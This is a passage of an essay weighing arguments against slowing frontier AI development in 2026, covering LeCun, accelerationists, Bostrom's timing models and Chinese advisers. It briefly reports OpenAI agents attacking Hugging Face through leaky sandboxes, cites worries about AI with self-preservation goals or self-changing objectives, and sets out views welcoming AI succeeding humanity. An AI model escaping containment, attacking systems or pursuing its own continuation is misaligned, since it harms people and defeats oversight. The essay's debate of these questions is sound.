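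LeCun concludes that language models mostly store and retrieve what people have already written. In a February talk in India, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (2026), he asks why systems that pass the bar exam cannot learn to drive in 20 hours, as a 17-year-old can. He said in a lecture that they are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world", according to The Brown Daily Herald's *AI pioneer Yann LeCun discusses new frontiers in the field* (2026). At a technology fair in Paris, he said there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*.

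LeCun told Manyika he had no doubt that machines would one day match people in all domains, including science. When the interviewer in India asked whether this would happen in our lifetime, he said it might in the lifetime of some people in the room, but possibly not in his.

### The proofs of 2026

Mathematics is the most direct test of the claim about retrieval. De Toffoli and Duede list the year's main results in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. In May, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids, in September, and hundreds of solutions to other open questions in October.

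On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. Nobody had written this proof before, so Claude could not have retrieved it.

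Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, stresses that much of the credit belongs to Alpöge. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) says the work took months of expert human guidance and does not mean that general intelligence has arrived. De Toffoli and Duede object that such proofs give people no insight. Neither point does much to support the view that language models only repeat what they have read, though both matter for the future of mathematics. LeCun said in May that AI tools were "still not very good at reasoning", as Capacity reported, but that is no longer true, at least for mathematics.

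LeCun can reply that he had already made an exception for mathematics. In February he said that models do more than retrieve when they write code and perhaps in some kinds of mathematics. In a speech at the United Nations, transcribed by Belshaw (2026) in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he explained that models "can invent new things a little bit" in these fields because a computer can check automatically whether a program works or a theorem holds. He added that self-improvement applies to hardly any other field. The proofs fit what he said, except for the words "a little bit". It is harder to say how much the exception covers.

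*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that AI could kill everyone. He argues that the methods should carry over to anything that can definitely be tested, including "make AI better at making AI". A computer can also test whether an intruder has got into a network, or whether a new training method makes fewer errors with the same computing power. Breaking into networks and improving training methods are software tasks, so they fall within LeCun's exception, and they are among the abilities that most worry advocates of a slowdown.

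AI could even do the research that supplies what LeCun says is missing. People who work on world models write code, train systems and measure how well those systems predict. If AI became very good at that work, language models' poor grasp of the physical world would not delay more capable systems for long. LeCun thinks the field still needs several conceptual breakthroughs, and experiments with robots take time however clever the experimenter is. He may be right, but that is a forecast about the speed of research, and it is less certain than his observations about what today's models cannot do.

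An AI system can do damage without understanding the physical world. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face entirely through software. Even if LeCun is right about household robots, he could still be wrong about the danger from systems that can't do physical chores.

Bengio disputes how much certainty anyone needs before taking precautions. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that a catastrophe such as extinction is so bad that even a 1 percent chance is unacceptable. By that standard, someone who thought LeCun was probably right about language models would still want precautions. To justify having "zero concerns," LeCun would have to be almost certain he is right, and the technical argument is not a proof and does not support that much confidence.

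### Gradual progress and the jet comparison

LeCun also expects enough time to make AI safe as it develops. In India he rejected the idea that researchers will one day discover the secret of human-level intelligence. "It's not going to be an event," he said. Machines already outdo people at a growing number of narrow tasks, he said, but how quickly a system learns new skills matters more for intelligence, and no single test will show when machines have overtaken us. In Seoul he said that because AI advances gradually in many fields, no AI with superhuman powers can suddenly appear and rule over people. With proper safety standards, he said, developing AI is safer than building jets.

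The comparison is partly sound. Engineers made jet aircraft safer by building them, testing them, studying the failures and improving the designs, without first having a complete theory of safety. Much of what OpenAI and Anthropic now know about controlling agents also comes from running them.

But aviation authorities can also keep products out of use. A manufacturer cannot sell a new engine to airlines until a regulator has certified it. After two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in the air in 1954, Britain grounded the whole fleet, and the redesigned aircraft did not enter service until 1958. This safety slowdown was costly, because Boeing's competing jet arrived the same month. Anyone who takes the comparison seriously should accept that an AI developer may also have to stop for years. The comparison also depends on engineers being able to study the first bad accident afterwards,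 whereas Bengio and Hinton fear one that leaves no chance to try again.

Gradual progress can also be fast. Suppose the capability of AI systems doubles smoothly every six months, and a new safeguard takes a year to design and test. By the time each safeguard is ready, the systems are four times as capable as those it was designed for, even without a sudden jump. Whether safety work keeps up depends on how fast it moves relative to AI capability, and a slowdown is one way to change that.

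The Riemann proof shows how gradual progress can still surprise people. AI had already proved a weaker result about the same problem. Yet Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that somebody at dinner the evening before the announcement asked him whether an AI proof was still several years off. Yudkowsky says that a week earlier, forecasters had predicted an AI proof in 2035.

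LeCun's own hopes for AI also make a smooth path less certain. He told the UN audience that another revolution in AI was coming and that it was "up for grabs", and he describes AMI Labs' aim as leapfrogging. He could reply that deep learning took decades to get from idea to product. But the next idea might not take as long, because far more money, computing power and AI assistance are available now.

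### Smarter than us, but working for us

LeCun thinks people will stay in charge of machines even when the machines surpass them. He compares these machines to the staff of a politician or professor, who are often smarter than their boss. "They'll do our bidding," he said in India. He told Manyika that people would keep directing AI systems because they are tools for helping our species.

In a 2019 *Scientific American* essay, LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the urge to dominate comes from evolution, which shaped social animals but not machines. A very intelligent system could therefore have no interest in power. Hinton usually answers that a capable system might seek control even without that interest, simply to do its job, because more control helps achieve almost any goal. Elsewhere in the Fortune article, Bengio warns of machines with "preservation goals" of their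 own.

LeCun's other argument is about design. A system with a world model can plan by searching for actions that it predicts will end as close as possible to a goal, without passing through any state forbidden by a rule called a guardrail. AMI Labs has described its systems in similar terms, as planning actions "while taking safety guidelines into account" (quoted in Kitson). Training can make a language model unlikely to give a harmful answer, but this kind of planner rejects every plan that it predicts will break the rule.

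This would be a real improvement, but the guarantee applies only to the states that the system predicts. LeCun's world models deliberately leave out detail, and a guardrail cannot protect anything they omit. Somebody also has to write *G* so that it rules out everything people would object to, including things they have not thought of.

Today's language models do not work this way, so LeCun relies on fine-tuning to make them safe. He said in Seoul that developers can train them not to give dangerous answers. But he told Manyika that such training is never complete, because people can ask an infinite number of questions. Outside the cases that the trainers covered, a model that seemed very smart may suddenly produce nonsense. If fine-tuning cannot ensure sensible answers to unusual questions, it cannot ensure safe ones either.

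His comments on the Hugging Face attack have a similar weakness. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, were "leaky and horribly designed". He called the incidents totally preventable. But Hinton's argument gives reason to expect systems to do what they were asked in ways their makers did not intend. LeCun also said that many AI laboratories lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity, which seems like a reason for them to learn it before they build stronger agents.

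### The printing press

LeCun's best-known comparison is with the printing press. He was using it by March 2024, in *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press*, a clip from Lex Fridman's podcast. In Paris in 2026, he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist printing, but it still led to mass literacy and the Enlightenment. He regards language models as the next such technology and calls limiting access to them "medieval obscurantism".

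His comparison reflects a political worry. In the UN speech he predicted that people would soon get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He argued that because every model is biased in some way, it would be dangerous for culture and democracy if a handful of American and Chinese companies supplied them all. He promotes Project Tapestry, in which institutions in many countries would train a shared open model on their own data, exchanging the model's parameters but not the data. Anyone could then adapt the model to their own language and values. His worry is close to Zuckerberg's fear of concentrated power, but LeCun is more concerned with what people read and believe than with whether one party's AI can defeat another's.

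In French Tech Journal's summary, LeCun compares AI to the printing press as a technology that spreads knowledge rather than generating it. The comparison therefore depends on his claim about retrieval. A press prints what somebody has written, and it cannot prove a theorem or break into a company's servers. As models do more of these things, limiting them becomes less like limiting books.

The comparison is also aimed at restrictions on access, which are different from a slowdown. A six-week delay in training does not take any existing model away from anyone. LeCun could answer that an effective slowdown would need to restrict open-weight models, because otherwise people outside the agreement could download them and develop them further. He does allow for precautions, and said in Paris, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no."

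Open weights, however, undermine his case for control, because people who can adapt an open model to their own purposes can usually also remove the guardrails that are meant to be fixed. Amodei made this objection in a statement Anthropic published in July, adding that a developer cannot withdraw weights once it has released them. LeCun replies to such fears that people overstate the dangers, and compares them to the spam and scams that came with email, which he says we dealt with. Amodei's main counterexample is biology, where he thinks an attacker with a capable model might create a pandemic virus quickly, while a defense would take years.

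### Who gains from the warnings

In his post of 22 November, LeCun wrote that Amodei's message since GPT-2 had "always been about hyping the dangers" so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would stay in control (quoted in Faisal 2026, *Yann LeCun Calls Anthropic's Dario Amodei a 'Medieval Obscurantist' in Open-Weights Feud*). LeCun was replying to a video of Amodei warning US senators in July 2023 that a company loses all control over a model once it releases the weights.

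GPT-2 is a fair example of a false alarm. OpenAI, where Amodei was then a research executive, held back the full version in February 2019 because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text. 凤凰网's *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人：中世纪邪教* (2026) describes a later test in which Cornell researchers scored the credibility of the model's output out of 10. The full version scored 6.91, and a half-size version that was already public scored 6.72. But a mistaken warning about a model that wrote fake news is weak evidence about models that can find weaknesses in software.

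Amodei denied the charge about open models in the July statement, writing that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models and calling those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He conceded that barring American businesses from using open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition, but said that this had never been his goal.

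Still, LeCun's suspicion has some basis. If outsiders can remove an open model's safeguards, the model may fail a test that a closed model with the same abilities passes, so a neutral rule could keep the strongest open models off the market. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) also notes that laboratories with closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. However, a company can profit from a true warning, so its motives don't show how dangerous the models are.

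LeCun's account of those motives is not entirely consistent. In May he advised people not to listen to chief executives, because they benefit from exaggerating how powerful their products are. In October he called their talk of extinction "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". Both could be true if the executives misjudged their audience, but then their warnings are weaker evidence of a clever commercial plan.

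LeCun's business interests only partly match his views. His company, AMI Labs, is easier to finance if investors believe that language models are a dead end. But he opposes a slowdown that would bind only the makers of large language models, even though it would give AMI Labs time to catch up.

Some people defend open models without sharing LeCun's confidence about AI. The programmer who blogs as antirez believes AI may be very dangerous in the near future, but considers open weights the mildest of the risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a frontier laboratory, while its staff are testing a new model.

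### If language models are not a dead end

If LeCun turned out to be wrong about language models and they led to human-level AI within a few years, part of his case for open models would still hold, as antirez's position shows. People would have the same reasons to want many assistants with different biases, though releasing a model could do more harm. His suspicion of Amodei's motives could still be right, but it would matter less once the warnings had proved correct.

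LeCun's expectation of gradual progress does not logically depend on the failings of language models. If he were wrong about those failings, he could still say that abilities will arrive one at a time, but he could no longer count on the decade or more in which he expects engineers to make the systems safe.

Almost everything would then depend on his claim that people can control machines smarter than themselves. That claim does not require language models to be weak, but his best argument for it concerns planners with built-in guardrails, which he is still trying to build. If language models became smarter than people before those planners were ready, the world would have very capable AI of a kind whose training he himself describes as incomplete. His other reasons therefore depend more than they seem to on his claim about language models, which is also the claim that the events of 2026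 have weakened most.

### No slowdown, with or without rivals

LeCun doesn't mention competitors in any of his reasons, so one can only infer what he would do as head of the only AI developer. It is fairly safe to infer that he wouldn't slow down. Even without rivals, waiting delays the benefits of a new system, and someone who sees no danger would gain nothing from it. LeCun might fix a badly designed sandbox as ordinary engineering, but he would have no reason to train the next model more slowly.

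LeCun's position depends on facts, unlike the view that delay is wrong in principle. If he came to believe that a dangerous system was close, most of his objections to slowing down would no longer apply. Gaining or losing rivals would not change his mind, because it is not evidence about how dangerous the technology is.

LeCun would probably dislike a single merged project, since it would leave people with even fewer sources of AI. He also thinks secrecy makes research worse. "The more secretive you become, the more you slow yourself down," he told Manyika, because outside scientists can no longer test an idea or improve it. On this view, a merged project that kept its work secret might well advance more slowly, but its researchers would also be more likely to misjudge what they had built.

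## Delay costs lives: the accelerationist founders

LeCun opposes a slowdown because he sees little danger in continuing. Accelerationists add that waiting is itself dangerous, because people die every day of diseases that better technology might cure. On their view, a delay has victims even if no one can identify them.

The people who argue most openly that delay costs lives do not run frontier developers. Marc Andreessen co-founded Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm with stakes in OpenAI and other AI companies. Guillaume Verdon, a physicist, founded Extropic, which designs chips for AI. Matthew Barnett co-founded Mechanize, a startup that builds practice environments for training AI agents. They can still influence frontier developers through money, arguments and, in Andreessen's case, political spending.

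### Andreessen's two essays

Andreessen published "Why AI Will Save the World" in June 2023, about two months after the Future of Life Institute's letter asked for a pause. As Shin (2023) reported, he called AI quite possibly "the most important—and best—thing our civilization has ever created". He called the idea that AI might decide to kill people a superstition, arguing that people build, own and control the machines. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he called the worry about AI a moral panic and divided those behind it into "Baptists" and "Bootleggers". The terms come from the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported out of conviction and bootleggers because it was good for business. LeCun in effect accuses Amodei of having the bootleggers' commercial motive.

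*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published in October of that year, defines accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". Andreessen argues that growth comes only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because populations in developed countries are shrinking and resources are limited, he says only technology can keep growth going. In his view, intelligence produces technology and AI adds to intelligence, so slowing AI slows almost everything else, including medicine. He concludes that preventing an AI from existing makes the deaths it would have averted "a form of murder".

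Nuclear power is his best example. He blames the Precautionary Principle for keeping civilian reactors from spreading. Under this principle, roughly, people should hold back a new technology until they have good evidence that it is safe. Coal smoke has killed far more people than reactor accidents, so caution did cost lives in countries that burned coal instead of building reactors. But the example has the same limit as LeCun's comparison with jets, since humanity survived the worst reactor accident and could build safer reactors afterwards.

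The manifesto considers only the deaths that delay would cause. Someone who wants a slowdown can agree that it would cause deaths and still expect it to save more lives than it loses. Andreessen does not compare the two because he thinks the risk of extinction is close to zero, and he lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralize society. His case for speed therefore depends on the same belief about extinction risk as LeCun's.

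### Effective accelerationism

Andreessen's list of "patron saints" begins with @BasedBeffJezos, the social media pseudonym of Guillaume Verdon, whom Forbes identified in December 2023. Bankless' *Why e/acc Is Right with Beff Jezos (Guillaume Verdon)* (2024) calls him a founding father of effective accelerationism, or e/acc. The name plays on effective altruism, a movement whose members have often warned about AI. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* reports that Verdon admits the first announcement of e/acc was partly a joke, but that it caught the attention of several founders and investors. Some of them put "e/acc" next to their names online.

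*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon wrote with another pseudonymous author, bayeslord, begins with physics, drawing on work by Jeremy England that suggests matter supplied with outside energy tends to arrange itself to absorb and dissipate more of it. Verdon and bayeslord see life, intelligence and capitalism as ever better ways of doing this, and want to follow the "will of the universe" by speeding the process up. The argument is weak because even if physics makes some future likely, that does not make it good, and a tendency as strong as the one they describe should not need anyone's help.

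Their case against central control is more substantial. They cite a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which can also be applied to companies. If each type of company always grows at its own constant rate, the faster-growing types take over, and the industry's average growth rate rises at a speed equal to the variance of those rates, with each type weighted by its share of the industry. If all the companies are alike, the variance is zero and the average stops rising. Verdon and bayeslord conclude that heavy regulation slows progress by suppressing variety, and the same reasoning would count against merging the frontier developers. But the theorem describes failures shrinking while successes grow, so it does not cover a failure that destroys the successful companies too, and growth is not always good for people.

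### Deaths on both sides

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, accepts that a slowdown could be right. Delaying AI by one year would seem clearly worthwhile to him if it cut the probability of human extinction by ten percentage points, but delaying it by ten years to cut that probability by one point would not.

A year's delay saves lives on average if the resulting reduction in the probability of extinction, multiplied by the number of people alive, is greater than the number who die that year because AI came too late for them. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If AI could have saved all of them, the delay would have to reduce the probability of extinction by more than 62 million divided by the world population of eight billion, or about 0.8 percentage points.

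Barnett's one-year delay easily passes this test, since ten points of risk amount to 800 million lives on average. His ten-year delay saves an average of 80 million lives and costs about 620 million. (He puts the deaths in a lost decade at nearly a billion, which is more than the current rate implies.)

By the same calculation, a six-week delay would lead to about seven million deaths. That figure is far too high for Anthropic's delay, because its rivals kept training and doctors and scientists could still use existing models. It would be closer to the truth for a coordinated slowdown, because the rivals would wait too.

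The break-even point falls if AI would not save everyone. If it would save only a tenth of those who die, a year's delay needs to reduce the risk by only 0.08 percentage points to break even. However, a long wait between the AI and the cures does not greatly reduce the deaths caused by delay. If the cures arrive ten years after the AI, delaying the AI by a year still delays the cures by a year.

Barnett doubts that slowing general-purpose AI while speeding up medical AI would avoid the trade-off. He argues that medical AI alone would probably not cure cancer or reverse aging, because medicine also needs factories, supply chains and other industries. He expects more from general-purpose agents that can do many kinds of work. People fear these same systems, but he writes that "you can't eliminate the danger without making them less useful."

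On these numbers, someone who puts the chance of extinction at half a percent would never accept a year's delay, because even removing the entire risk would not justify it. Someone who puts the chance at 20 percent should accept the delay if it cut the risk by a twentieth, or one percentage point.

### Bostrom's two papers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has published two papers on this trade-off, in 2003 and 2026, and they reach nearly opposite conclusions because he counts different people. In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), he counts everyone who might ever live. He estimated that if people could settle the nearby galaxies, every second of delay would lose at least a hundred trillion potential lives. He still concluded that people who want to maximize total well-being should put safety ahead of speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. If a good future would last a billion years,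 a delay of ten million years loses only 1 percent of it, so reducing the risk of never reaching that future by one percentage point is worth a delay of about ten million years.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only the effects on people already alive. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die without some medical breakthrough. They have about 40 years left on average. He supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone immediately, the launch raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40. This holds if *x* is below about 97 percent. That limit depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure, and would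 fall to 33 percent if superintelligence added only 20 years.

These figures compare launching now with never launching. Bostrom then asks how long to wait if safety research keeps reducing the risk. Let *m*₀ = 1/40 be a person's yearly risk of death before superintelligence and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 the risk afterwards, and let the probability of catastrophe fall continuously at a rate *k*. In his basic model it is worth waiting until that probability has fallen to

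*P*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁) / (*m*₀ + *k*).

If a year of research removes a tenth of the remaining risk, *k* is about 0.105 and *P*\* is about 19 percent. If it removes half, *P*\* is about 3 percent. The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not the risk they should accept when they stop waiting. The table gives some of the optimal waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

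| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

When research makes very slow progress, waiting reduces the risk so little that it is usually best to launch at once, even with a 50 percent risk of killing everyone. Long waits make sense when the risk is high and research reduces it slowly but steadily.

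The death rate in this model is too high for short delays. A constant yearly risk of 1/40 gives the right average of 40 remaining years, but it implies that 2.5 percent of people, or about 200 million, die each year. In reality about 0.8 percent do, because most people are decades away from old age. With 0.8 percent in the formula, and research that removes a tenth of the risk each year, the acceptable risk falls from 19 to about 6 percent. The best wait from a starting risk of 20 percent grows from eight months to about eleven years. Eleven years is somewhat too long, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age, but the best wait would still be several years.

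Bostrom also calculates that the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years if people value each future year 3 percent less than the one before. If life after superintelligence is also twice as good, the wait disappears.

More important, he expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable enough to be superintelligent, because they can then study the system itself. In several of his scenarios, research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first few months after that point, 25 percent a year over the following year, and more slowly later. The best pause in these scenarios often lasts between about four months and a little over a year. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards the capability and be ready to slow down before using it fully. Amodei made a similar point about the pause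 proposed in 2023.

Only part of this supports the accelerationists. Andreessen objects to any deceleration, which would include the pause Bostrom recommends. Bostrom's analysis also leaves out future generations, and he says it does not imply any particular policy. But he does list many ways a pause could do harm, such as coming too early or moving the work to less scrupulous developers.

### What a year of delay would buy

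Barnett's argument doesn't depend on the 97 percent figure, because he thinks AI is very unlikely to cause extinction and that delay would barely reduce the risk. He argues that planes, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, saw what went wrong and fixed it, so halting AI development would mostly interrupt that process. He adds that language models have become better at doing what users want and following safety guidelines, and he sees no evidence that their good behavior is deceptive.

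Barnett published this in January 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The attack makes the record of good behavior less reassuring, though it does not show that those agents were deceiving anyone. His argument about learning from use also does not clearly favor speed. One reader, titotal, replied that people find it harder to adapt to a technology when it changes very quickly.

Some people want AI development to slow down now so that progress is fast in the long run. Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, writes, "Slow AI is smooth AI, smooth AI is fast AI". An accelerationist could favor this approach if a serious accident would otherwise lead governments to stop development for much longer.

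Barnett also responds to "Astronomical Waste". He argues that its reasoning applies to an asteroid, which would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, but not to AI systems that destroyed humanity and then built a civilization of their own. He writes that their victory would be an absolute disaster for the people now alive but would not leave the universe empty. He also doubts that anyone can predict how a delay today would affect the next billion years. If he is right, the number of possible future people no longer counts in the comparison, and only the break-even calculation for living people remains.

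This answer depends on AI systems having lives that matter morally. Bostrom has warned of a technologically advanced world without conscious beings, which he called "a Disneyland without children". Barnett thinks there is no good reason to assume that only biological lives can matter morally. But we do not know that the lives of AI systems would, and if they did not, the loss would be close to the one Bostrom described in 2003.

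### Deferred benefits, lost futures and consent

Critics of accelerationism reply that a delay mostly postpones the benefits of AI. If cures come a year late, everyone who survives the year still gets them, whereas after extinction no one does. The calculation above already allows for this, because it counts only the people who die during the delay. But the claim that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" does little to settle whether to slow down, because less than 1 percent of living people would die during a year's delay, while extinction would kill all of them.

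Accelerationists can answer that a pause might last far longer than anyone intended. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, wolajacy (2026) argues that AI progress depends on a rush of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period with little money or progress. On this view, the choice is between superintelligence soon and perhaps never, and wolajacy considers never getting it worse than a moderate risk of extinction. This objection is stronger against a full pause than against Amodei's plan, under which companies would keep training and selling better models and investors would still have something to invest in.

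Extinction is also irreversible in a way that many separate deaths are not. If a thousand patients each have an operation with a 20 percent risk of death, about two hundred will die, and the surgeons can learn from those deaths. If everyone in the world shared a single operation with the same risk, the expected share of deaths would be the same, but there would be a 20 percent chance that nobody survived to learn anything. Adding up expected years of life, as Bostrom does, treats the two cases as equal. Many people would not, because they care whether their children and society outlive them.

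The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but a company that launches superintelligence would put billions of people at risk without asking them. Those people would also disagree about when to launch. Bostrom notes that old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch, while young and comfortable people have less reason to hurry.

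Barnett replies that caution is not neutral, because governments would have to coerce people to slow them down, and he favors a presumption of liberty. One could add that people who die waiting for a cure did not consent to the delay. This is a fair point against anyone who thinks a slowdown needs no justification. But a presumption of liberty does not normally cover risking bystanders' lives. When every choice would impose something on people who object, societies usually decide through politics. Accelerationists tend to distrust that process, and Andreessen counts "statism" and "central planning" among his enemies.

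### Welcoming successors

Some supporters of rapid progress also accept that AI may replace humanity. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate". Verdon counts himself among the movement's post-humanists, who think intelligence must take non-biological forms to spread to the stars. He and bayeslord dismiss the worry that these machines might not be conscious by saying that conscious ones would have an evolutionary advantage, but they offer no evidence for this.

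Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training AI systems through rewards) and a winner of the Turing Award for 2024, has made the best-known case for succession. In a 2023 talk called "AI Succession", he said that people should prepare for AI to succeed them and not resist it. He set out an argument in four steps in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No single authority speaks for humanity or decides how the world should be run.
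2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded that succession to digital minds or augmented humans is inevitable, but the four steps show at most that it is likely. Whether it would be good is a separate question, and his hopeful view comes partly from thinking of AI systems as humanity's offspring. A coordinated slowdown would be an attempt to change the situation described in the first step.

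Google co-founder Larry Page reportedly holds a similar view, but the evidence is second-hand. In his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, physicist Max Tegmark describes hearing Page argue with Musk at a party and defend digital life as a natural and desirable next stage of cosmic evolution. Musk has often said that Page called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans. He tells the story to explain why he helped found OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, so he is not a neutral witness.

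Andreessen's manifesto takes the opposite view on succession. He writes that machines work for people and that we will always be "the masters of technology". But his list of patron saints includes Verdon and Nick Land, a philosopher often associated with the idea that technological progress will leave humanity behind.

The succession view also fits badly with the cost-of-delay argument, although both favor speed. Andreessen's talk of murder makes sense only if each living person's death is a terrible loss. Someone who would not mind AI replacing everyone has little reason to hurry to cure people's diseases. Barnett avoids this conflict because he thinks replacement would be a disaster for the living, though not one on a cosmic scale.

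### The calls of 2026

The main accelerationist texts predate the slowdown debate of 2026. Andreessen wrote his two essays partly in response to the pause debate of 2023, and Barnett's article appeared eight months before Amodei's essay. Applying their arguments to Amodei's proposals therefore requires inference.

Amodei did get a direct answer from Ben Goertzel, who started SingularityNET, a project to develop AI on a decentralized network. Two days after the September essay, Goertzel (2026) published *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, which calls the proposal "dubious" and says Yudkowsky's thesis that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies is "extremely incorrect". Goertzel's objections are closer to LeCun's than to Andreessen's, since he disputes the danger and looks for hidden motives behind the call to slow down.

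None of these writers discusses what the head of a sole developer should do. The argument that delay leads to deaths implies that such a person should hurry unless waiting would reduce the risk enough, because patients die at the same rate however many companies there are. However, Bostrom finds a pause relatively attractive when the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions, partly because the pause ends when a competitor catches up. A developer with no competitors could pause for longer, but nothing outside the company would end the pause.

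Accelerationists would probably oppose having a sole developer at all. Andreessen names monopolies among his enemies and gives their motto as "We don't care, because we don't have to." He would expect a company without rivals to be slow, but would not think its slowness made it safer, because he believes the threat of losing customers makes companies correct their mistakes.

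## Development comes first: heads of Chinese laboratories and state advisers

American accelerationists oppose a slowdown on behalf of people who might die waiting for a cure, while Chinese opponents talk more about their country, which wants to catch up with the United States in AI. These Chinese opponents have quite different roles. The heads of state-backed institutes advise the government but do not run the leading commercial models. The founders of companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu compete with one another as well as with OpenAI. The ministries speak for the state, and when they answered Amodei they had American chip controls in mind as well as the speed of AI.

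### The Hong Kong forum

On 2 December 2026, two days after Amodei and Altman published their latest essays, several senior Chinese AI advisers discussed the calls for a slowdown at a forum in Hong Kong. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology organized the forum with Tsinghua University and the National University of Singapore, according to Xinhua's *专家学者汇聚香港共商AI全球治理* (2026). The South China Morning Post reported the panel's remarks the next day. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) and *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026) draw on its account.

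Gao Wen directs Peng Cheng Laboratory, a state-backed research institute in Shenzhen, and sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy. He said that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back "simply because of one concern or another." He said regulators should focus on making systems trustworthy, but he thought they should restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or change their own objectives.

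Gong Ke, who heads an institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests. He pointed to civil aviation, where strict safety rules exist alongside constant innovation, and called AI an engineering system that people build, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He also wanted companies to be required to report incidents.

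Xue Lan, who runs Tsinghua's institute for international AI governance and chaired the panel, was more cautious. He warned that the companies building the leading models may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits they have set for it.

### How much Gao's exception covers

Gao's exception is narrower than a slowdown, because developers of all other systems could continue at full speed. His reported remarks don't make clear how much narrower. Much of the discussion in Hong Kong was about recursive self-improvement, and the panelists agreed that the industry is already dealing with it. An AI system that designs its successor helps decide what the successor will aim at. If that counts as changing its own objectives, Gao would restrict the same work that Amodei wants to put under a speed limit. If Gao meant only a running system that rewrites its own goal, his exception covers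 very little of what laboratories do today.

"Design limits" are also hard to define for a language model. Engineers calculate a bridge's maximum load before construction, but AI developers learn much of what a model can do by testing it after training. Xue's warning therefore matters for Gao's proposal. If a company cannot tell beforehand which model will cross a limit, a rule that applies only to models that cross it will sometimes come too late. Regulators would have to restrict models that might cross it, which is much closer to what supporters of a slowdown want.

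Gong's two guides to the right pace can also conflict, since evidence of a serious fault may favor waiting while the market rewards the company that releases first. His comparison with aviation is more complete than LeCun's because he includes the strict rules. Compulsory reporting helps airlines learn from one another's mistakes, but the reports come after something has gone wrong, so they help most with dangers that first appear in small accidents.

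### Huawei: catch up, then judge

Xu Zhijun, Huawei's rotating chairman, has given the most direct answer to the September calls of any head of a Chinese company. 凤凰网's *美国巨头们呼吁放缓AI开发* (2026) reports that he thinks people in China may sense AI's risks much less strongly than people in the American industry do. He said Chinese developers should first catch up, because only developers with sufficiently advanced technology can really perceive the dangers of building it. He expects them to judge the risks as the American companies do once they reach that level.

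Xu is postponing the question of a slowdown, not rejecting one for good. Unlike Hassabis's or Altman's, his condition depends on how capable a developer's own models are, not on whether its rivals agree to slow down. Amodei reasoned similarly about the pause proposed in 2023. If American researchers learned little about controlling strong models from weak ones, Chinese researchers would learn little too.

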